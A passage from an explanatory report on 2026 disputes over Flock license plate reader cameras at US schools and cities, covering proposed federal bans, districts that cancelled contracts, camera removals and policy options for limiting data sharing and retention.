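- The district couldn't share plate data with nongovernmental third parties. This might block the planned connection between Flock's cameras and Raptor's dismissal software, since Raptor is a private company.
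- Flock couldn't add facial recognition to its cameras.

The sharing ban doesn't appear to cover other police agencies, so thousands of them could probably still search a district's cameras through the national lookup. The bill's main provisions also don't restrict searches by vehicle description. According to *Press Releases* from Sen. Hawley's office, Flock agreed in a letter that Congress should create a federal framework for the technology. Chad Marlow, a lawyer at the ACLU, told Smalley that only a ban would fully protect people.

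The Ban Flock Act would stop federal agencies from using plate readers and cut off federal funding to state and local governments that use them, according to the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez's *Ocasio-Cortez, Sanders, Merkley Unveil Ban Flock Act* (2026). If that includes school districts and all their federal funding, the bill would effectively ban plate readers at nearly every public school, because federal money covers roughly a tenth of what public schools spend. A district of Alvin's size would lose around $50 million a year at average costs, while Alvin's eight cameras cost about $20,000. If the bill applies only to police grants, a district with no police department might lose nothing.

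The Atlanta Focal counts at least seven other bills before Congress. Representative Rashida Tlaib's *Get the Flock Out of Our Communities Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), one of the toughest, would prohibit state and local governments from spending federal money on plate readers and give them 30 days to remove any they had bought that way. It would have barred Clark County's schools from buying cameras with a Justice Department grant, as Flock had suggested they do. Governments could keep cameras bought with local taxes, like Fulton's, but doing so would make them ineligible for certain federal grants.

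Republicans Thomas Massie and Eric Burlison have proposed a similar bill, the Flock-Off Act. It would give state and local recipients of federal money 180 days to stop using systems paid for with federal funds, according to Burlison's office. A district notified in September could keep its cameras on through the fall semester, while Tlaib's deadline would fall in October.

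## Which schools have refused or removed the cameras, and how?

Three Ohio districts (Cleveland, Worthington and Olentangy) ended their Flock contracts in 2026. The school board in Fairfax County, Virginia, banned plate readers from its property, although there were none there, and school police in Clark County, Nevada, dropped the idea of buying them. Cameras at schools in Aurora, Colorado, were turned off after the city council discussed them.

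Three cancellations would be under 3% of the more than 100 school systems that have bought from Flock. Cities aren't leaving in large numbers either. The Collegian, Colorado State University's student newspaper, cites a tracker listing about 100 municipalities that had canceled, suspended or rejected Flock contracts in 2026. Even if all of them had been customers, they would be less than 2% of the roughly 7,000 police agencies that use Flock.

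### The Ohio districts that left

Cleveland's schools had the most cameras to give up, 201. Before their contract was due to expire in mid-July, the residents' group Flock NO CLE wrote an open letter to the school board objecting to the cost, the photographing of people not suspected of a crime, and possible use by immigration authorities. The group also wrote that there was "no independent research supporting this company's claims around crime reduction", Signal Cleveland reported. An independent study has since found a modest fall in car theft after police installed Flock cameras, but there is still no such research at schools.

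Lamont Dodson, the district's security chief, wanted to keep the cameras, partly because thieves and vandals had damaged staff cars in school parking lots in late 2025. According to Government Technology, he also said that no one outside the district except Cleveland police could search the cameras, and that nobody had run an immigration-related search on the network.

An audit then showed that 92% of the searches came from law enforcement outside the area, Wild reported on October 14. The security chief had described the network as closed to outsiders.

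On October 26, the district announced that it wouldn't extend the contract and had told Flock to suspend the cameras on its property, according to Cedar News' *Cleveland, Ohio Metropolitan School District ends contract with Flock Safety* (2026). The district cited "careful consideration" but gave no specific reason. The timing suggests the audit mattered, but activists had also been campaigning against the contract since at least May, and the district was laying off teachers. It is unclear what arrangement kept the cameras running after mid-July.

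Worthington and Olentangy, two suburban districts north of Columbus, had canceled their Flock contracts by the beginning of September. Worthington cited the potential loss of public trust, while Olentangy canceled quietly over the summer, according to Geniusz (2026), in *Worthington and Olentangy school districts cancel their Flock contracts*. Other districts may have canceled just as quietly, in which case the total is higher than three.

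A state grant had covered most of the cost, so Worthington had little of its own money at stake. Its concern about trust is reasonable, because a school district depends on students and parents to report threats. A camera could do more harm than good if it made some families wary of talking to the school, though nobody has measured whether this happens.

### Who owned the cameras in Aurora?

The Flock cameras at Aurora's schools were turned off around the end of September 2026, after the city council discussed them over a weekend. They were also scheduled for removal (CBS News, *Flock cameras at Aurora schools turned off, scheduled for removal*).

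It is unclear who owned the cameras. The council's involvement suggests they belonged to the city or its police, who already used Flock's drones, according to Westword. But a school district could have switched off its own cameras in response to the debate. If the city owned them, a future council might be able to bring them back without a school board vote.

### Why some towns put bags over their cameras

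Customers that end their contracts usually can't take the cameras down themselves, because they lease them from Flock. City workers in Columbus, Ohio, covered the city's cameras with black plastic bags in September after the mayor paused use of the cameras. The city had 65, according to WYSU's *Columbus begins covering up the city's 65 Flock cameras* (2026).

Verona, Wisconsin, needed weeks to get rid of its three Flock cameras. After the city council voted to stop using them, staff repeatedly asked Flock to take them away. Flock told the staff not to remove the cameras themselves, and a Flock employee wasn't sure whether the company could disable them remotely. A Flock work order scheduled the cameras for maintenance instead of removal. The city finally covered them with trash bags until Flock came to collect them, according to emails obtained for 404 Media's *Flock ‘Objects to Our Removing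 Their Equipment’*.

Verona's mayor, Luke Diaz, said he was "100% certain" that the cameras were still working after the contract ended. Flock told 404 Media that the discrepancy arose because Verona had voted not to renew its contract rather than cancel it partway through. Cleveland's schools also chose not to extend their contract, so the same confusion could arise there. A school board can reduce the risk by getting Flock to agree in writing to dates for switching off and removing the cameras.

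The end of a contract, the shutoff of the cameras and their removal can be far apart. Flagstaff, Arizona, shut off all 32 of its cameras immediately after the council voted unanimously in December 2025 to end the contract, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Flagstaff deactivates all 32 Flock Safety cameras following council vote* (2025). In Fort Collins, Colorado, police said they could cut off their access to the data at once, but that removing the cameras might take longer because of contract, permit and hardware issues, according to FC Report. The city of Cleveland's cameras, which are separate from the schools', kept running for weeks after their contract expired on June 29, according to the ACLU of Ohio.

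A camera that is still on may keep photographing every car that enters the parking lot even after the district's staff can no longer log in. Covering the camera with a bag prevents this without damaging Flock's equipment, but earlier plate reads stay in the database until their retention period ends.

Auditors for the City of Austin, Texas, found unclear wording and undefined phrases in its Flock contract. They warned that the company might be able to keep parts of the scans beyond the city's seven-day limit and share them with outside police. A district that is leaving Flock should therefore ask the company to confirm in writing what it has deleted.

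### Districts and cities that kept them

Most districts that bought Flock cameras have probably kept them. Renewals attract less attention than cancellations, so it is unclear how many districts renewed or added cameras in 2026.

Several districts have defended their cameras this year. Oconomowoc, Wisconsin, cited thefts and vandalism; Buford, Georgia, cited residency fraud; and Fulton County, Georgia, cited the fatal shooting at Palmetto Elementary School.

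The clearer examples are cities that kept their cameras but added limits. Shaker Heights, which borders Cleveland, signed an amended contract in June, restricted outside agencies' access to its data and adopted stricter internal rules. Mayor David Weiss called the cameras a "valuable law enforcement tool" in the city's *Shaker Heights Enacts Additional Restrictions on License Plate Reader Technology* (2026). Axios' *Resistance to Flock cameras grows in Cleveland* (2026) reports that neighboring Cleveland Heights barred the use of its Flock data for civil immigration enforcement. A Flock spokesman told Axios that the company supports communities "taking an active role" in setting such policies.

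The safety committee of Cleveland's city council voted against extending the city's $250,000 contract, although Deputy Police Chief Jarod Schlacht warned that losing the cameras would be "crippling", Signal Cleveland reported. The full council later let police keep their 100 cameras for six more months.

Police in Columbus also defended their cameras in July. An official said the community would get what it asked for, but that "we will solve fewer crimes" and that this was "demonstrable and beyond dispute" (WVXU, 2026). Some cases probably would go unsolved without the cameras, such as those in which a witness remembers only part of a plate. But the size of the loss is in dispute, and researchers in Charlotte, North Carolina, found no clear gain in solved cases from a large camera network. Fort Collins's council accepted that the cameras might help solve some crimes, but ended its contract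 partly because it hadn't seen enough local data on results.

### A district that had only borrowed cameras

Clark County's school police had searched other agencies' Flock cameras for at least two years before the public found out in August 2026. The district soon paused the searches and promised to announce after a review whether it would resume them (Aldrete, 2026, *Clark County School District to pause use of Flock cameras*).

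The ACLU of Nevada objected to leaving that decision to the police. On September 23, its executive director, Athar Haseebullah, asked the school trustees to put the cameras on a public agenda and hear comments before the police used them again. He called it a "governance issue" that an internal review by the school police and their new chief couldn't settle (ACLU of Nevada's *ACLUNV Urges CCSD Trustees to Agendize Flock Surveillance Use* (2026)).

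Less than two weeks later, the school police said they wouldn't pursue a contract. Hernandez reports that the announcement followed concerns from community members. It gave the campaigners much of what they wanted, but it came from the police, not the trustees, so a later chief could presumably reverse it. It also may not rule out borrowing cameras again, since the district had been able to search them without buying any.

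Students have been less visible in these campaigns than residents' groups and the ACLU, although the ACLU publishes a toolkit for students. DeFlock The USA's *Students Push Back on Flock Cameras at School* (2026) describes a student challenge but doesn't name the school, so it is weak evidence of a wider movement. More usefully, it suggests that families ask who operates the cameras, how long the data is kept, which outside agencies can search it and whether the public had a say. Families may also want to ask for the audit log, because those in Cleveland would have received a wrong answer about outside agencies.

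### Fairfax's ban and the road outside

Fairfax County's school board voted unanimously on September 24 to prohibit the "installation, procurement, or leasing" of plate readers on property it owns. The district had no plate readers and wasn't planning to get any (Lopez, 2026, *School board bans Flock-style license plate readers on FCPS property*). The ban doesn't affect its ordinary video cameras, speed cameras or school bus cameras.

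Kyle McDaniel, the board's vice chair, introduced the motion. He cited privacy concerns but mainly argued that the district should spend its budget on educating its 177,000 students. "We are not a police department," he said. This argument applies whether or not the cameras work. It is also easier to act on before a district has bought any cameras, because it has no contract to end and no security chief who relies on them.

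The ban has an obvious limit. Suppose the senior with the gray Honda attends a Fairfax high school. No camera may stand at the entrance to the student parking lot, but a county police camera on the road outside could still read the plate every morning. The school board has no control over that camera. The county's Board of Supervisors does, and on November 17 it voted 6-4 for stricter rules. It directed county officials to work with the police to:

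- cut retention from 21 days to seven
- limit searches to the roughly 50 officers assigned to the police's Real Time Crime Center
- stop sharing with other police agencies, unless the law requires it, until there is a regional system for sharing with Washington, D.C., and Maryland
- move the data from Amazon's servers to the county's own and keep Flock from accessing it
- set more audit standards and publish the cameras' locations
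- switch to another vendor.

Annandale Today's *Board approves guidelines for Flock cameras* (2026) reports that Jimmy Bierman, one of the four supervisors who voted no, wanted to "immediately end our relationship with Flock", and that the others who voted no raised concerns about privacy, trust or the lack of public discussion. The close vote therefore doesn't mean that the four wanted looser rules. Rodney Lusk, who voted yes, said the county had a responsibility to keep residents safe.

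Under the limit on who can search, a county officer stationed at a high school would have to ask someone at the center to look up a student's or parent's car. Cutting retention to seven days would reduce the stored reads of the Honda from about 30 to 10 at a camera it passes twice each school day.

Private cameras are another gap in the rules, which apply to plate readers that the county police operate or can access, according to Fairfax County's *Board approves new restrictions on Automated License Plate Reader technology* (2026). The county has no legal authority over equipment it doesn't own, such as a camera at a shopping center across from a school. It can only encourage private owners to adopt its guidelines. The supervisors' safety committee is due to review progress on December 15.

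In other places, even more cameras fall outside these decisions. Fort Collins's decision covered only 15 of about 50 Flock cameras in the city. Signal Cleveland reports that Cuyahoga County, which includes Cleveland, has more than 1,700 plate readers. The school district's 201 were less than an eighth of that number, so a teacher driving across the city will still pass many others.

### Between keeping and removing

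A school board that doesn't want to remove its cameras can still limit them. Each of the main options helps with a different problem:

| Option | What it improves | What it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| No outside sharing | Distant agencies can't search the school's cameras | Local police with access can search on their behalf |
| Shorter retention | Less history for anyone to search | Alerts, and searches for the past few days |
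| Published logs | Parents and reporters can look for misuse | Misuse comes to light only afterwards |
| Another vendor | The district no longer depends on Flock | The new cameras still record every car |

Ending outside sharing would have the largest effect on a district like Alvin, Texas, where thousands of agencies could search eight cameras. However, the district's own police could no longer run statewide or nationwide searches. The district could still share directly with the city police, as Cleveland's schools thought they were doing.

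The district also has to check that the setting works. In Mountain View, California, police found that the statewide lookup had been on for 29 of their 30 cameras since installation, against their policy. More than 250 California agencies had run about 600,000 unauthorized searches. The police chief shut off all the cameras on February 2, 2026, and the city council ended the contract three weeks later, according to recommendations published by the City of Berkeley (2026), which attribute the problem to Flock silently switching the feature on.

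A city and its schools may have separate camera networks, so a city that closes its own may still have an open one at its schools unless the two coordinate. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, told Fortune (2026) that school-owned cameras could give immigration authorities "side-door" access to local data. Flock denied that its contracts contain such a loophole.

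Keeping plate reads for less time does more to hide people's routines than to protect them from a particular search. A week of reads can't show that a parent visited a clinic every Tuesday for a month. But Flock says that when users search without a full plate number, they usually do so within a week, so police should lose little from a seven-day limit.

Search logs can reveal misuse only if someone reads them. Columbus paused its cameras after discovering, about two years later, that an officer had searched for one plate dozens of times in 2024, apparently without an investigation. Published logs might have exposed the pattern sooner if they showed that the same person kept searching for the same car, but published logs may not show this. In Cleveland, later records left out officers' names that had appeared in earlier ones. The city blamed a change by Flock, which said that it redacts names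 only from records of outside agencies' searches, according to Signal Cleveland.

Tighter rules don't always persuade city councils to keep the cameras. Flagstaff's council ended its contract after police had cut data retention from 30 days to 14 and restricted sharing to local agencies. The council in Oxford, Ohio, considered keeping its cameras with added safeguards but voted 6-1 in August to end its contract. Council member Bill Snavely praised the city's own police and said the concern was how other departments would use the data (WYSU's *Oxford terminates Flock contract* (2026)).

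Several cities have replaced Flock with Axon, a rival that also makes other police equipment. In Denver, the council president broke a 6-6 tie to approve a one-year contract that replaces 110 Flock cameras with 50 from Axon, according to the ACLU of Colorado. Reno, Nevada, voted 5-2 in October for an eight-year, $21.8 million agreement that includes plate readers (Heath (2026), in *Flock is out in Reno*). Cleveland's mayor has proposed a similar switch for the city's police (Lewis and Castele (2026), in *Cleveland looks to drop Flock, use Axon license plate readers*).

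Changing vendors makes sense for a school if the main problem is distrust of Flock. It doesn't help a parent who objects to any record of their drive to school, and an outdated hot list can still lead police to the wrong car. Denver's switch will probably do more for privacy than Reno's, because it removes more than half of the cameras and the new contract comes up for renewal after a year.
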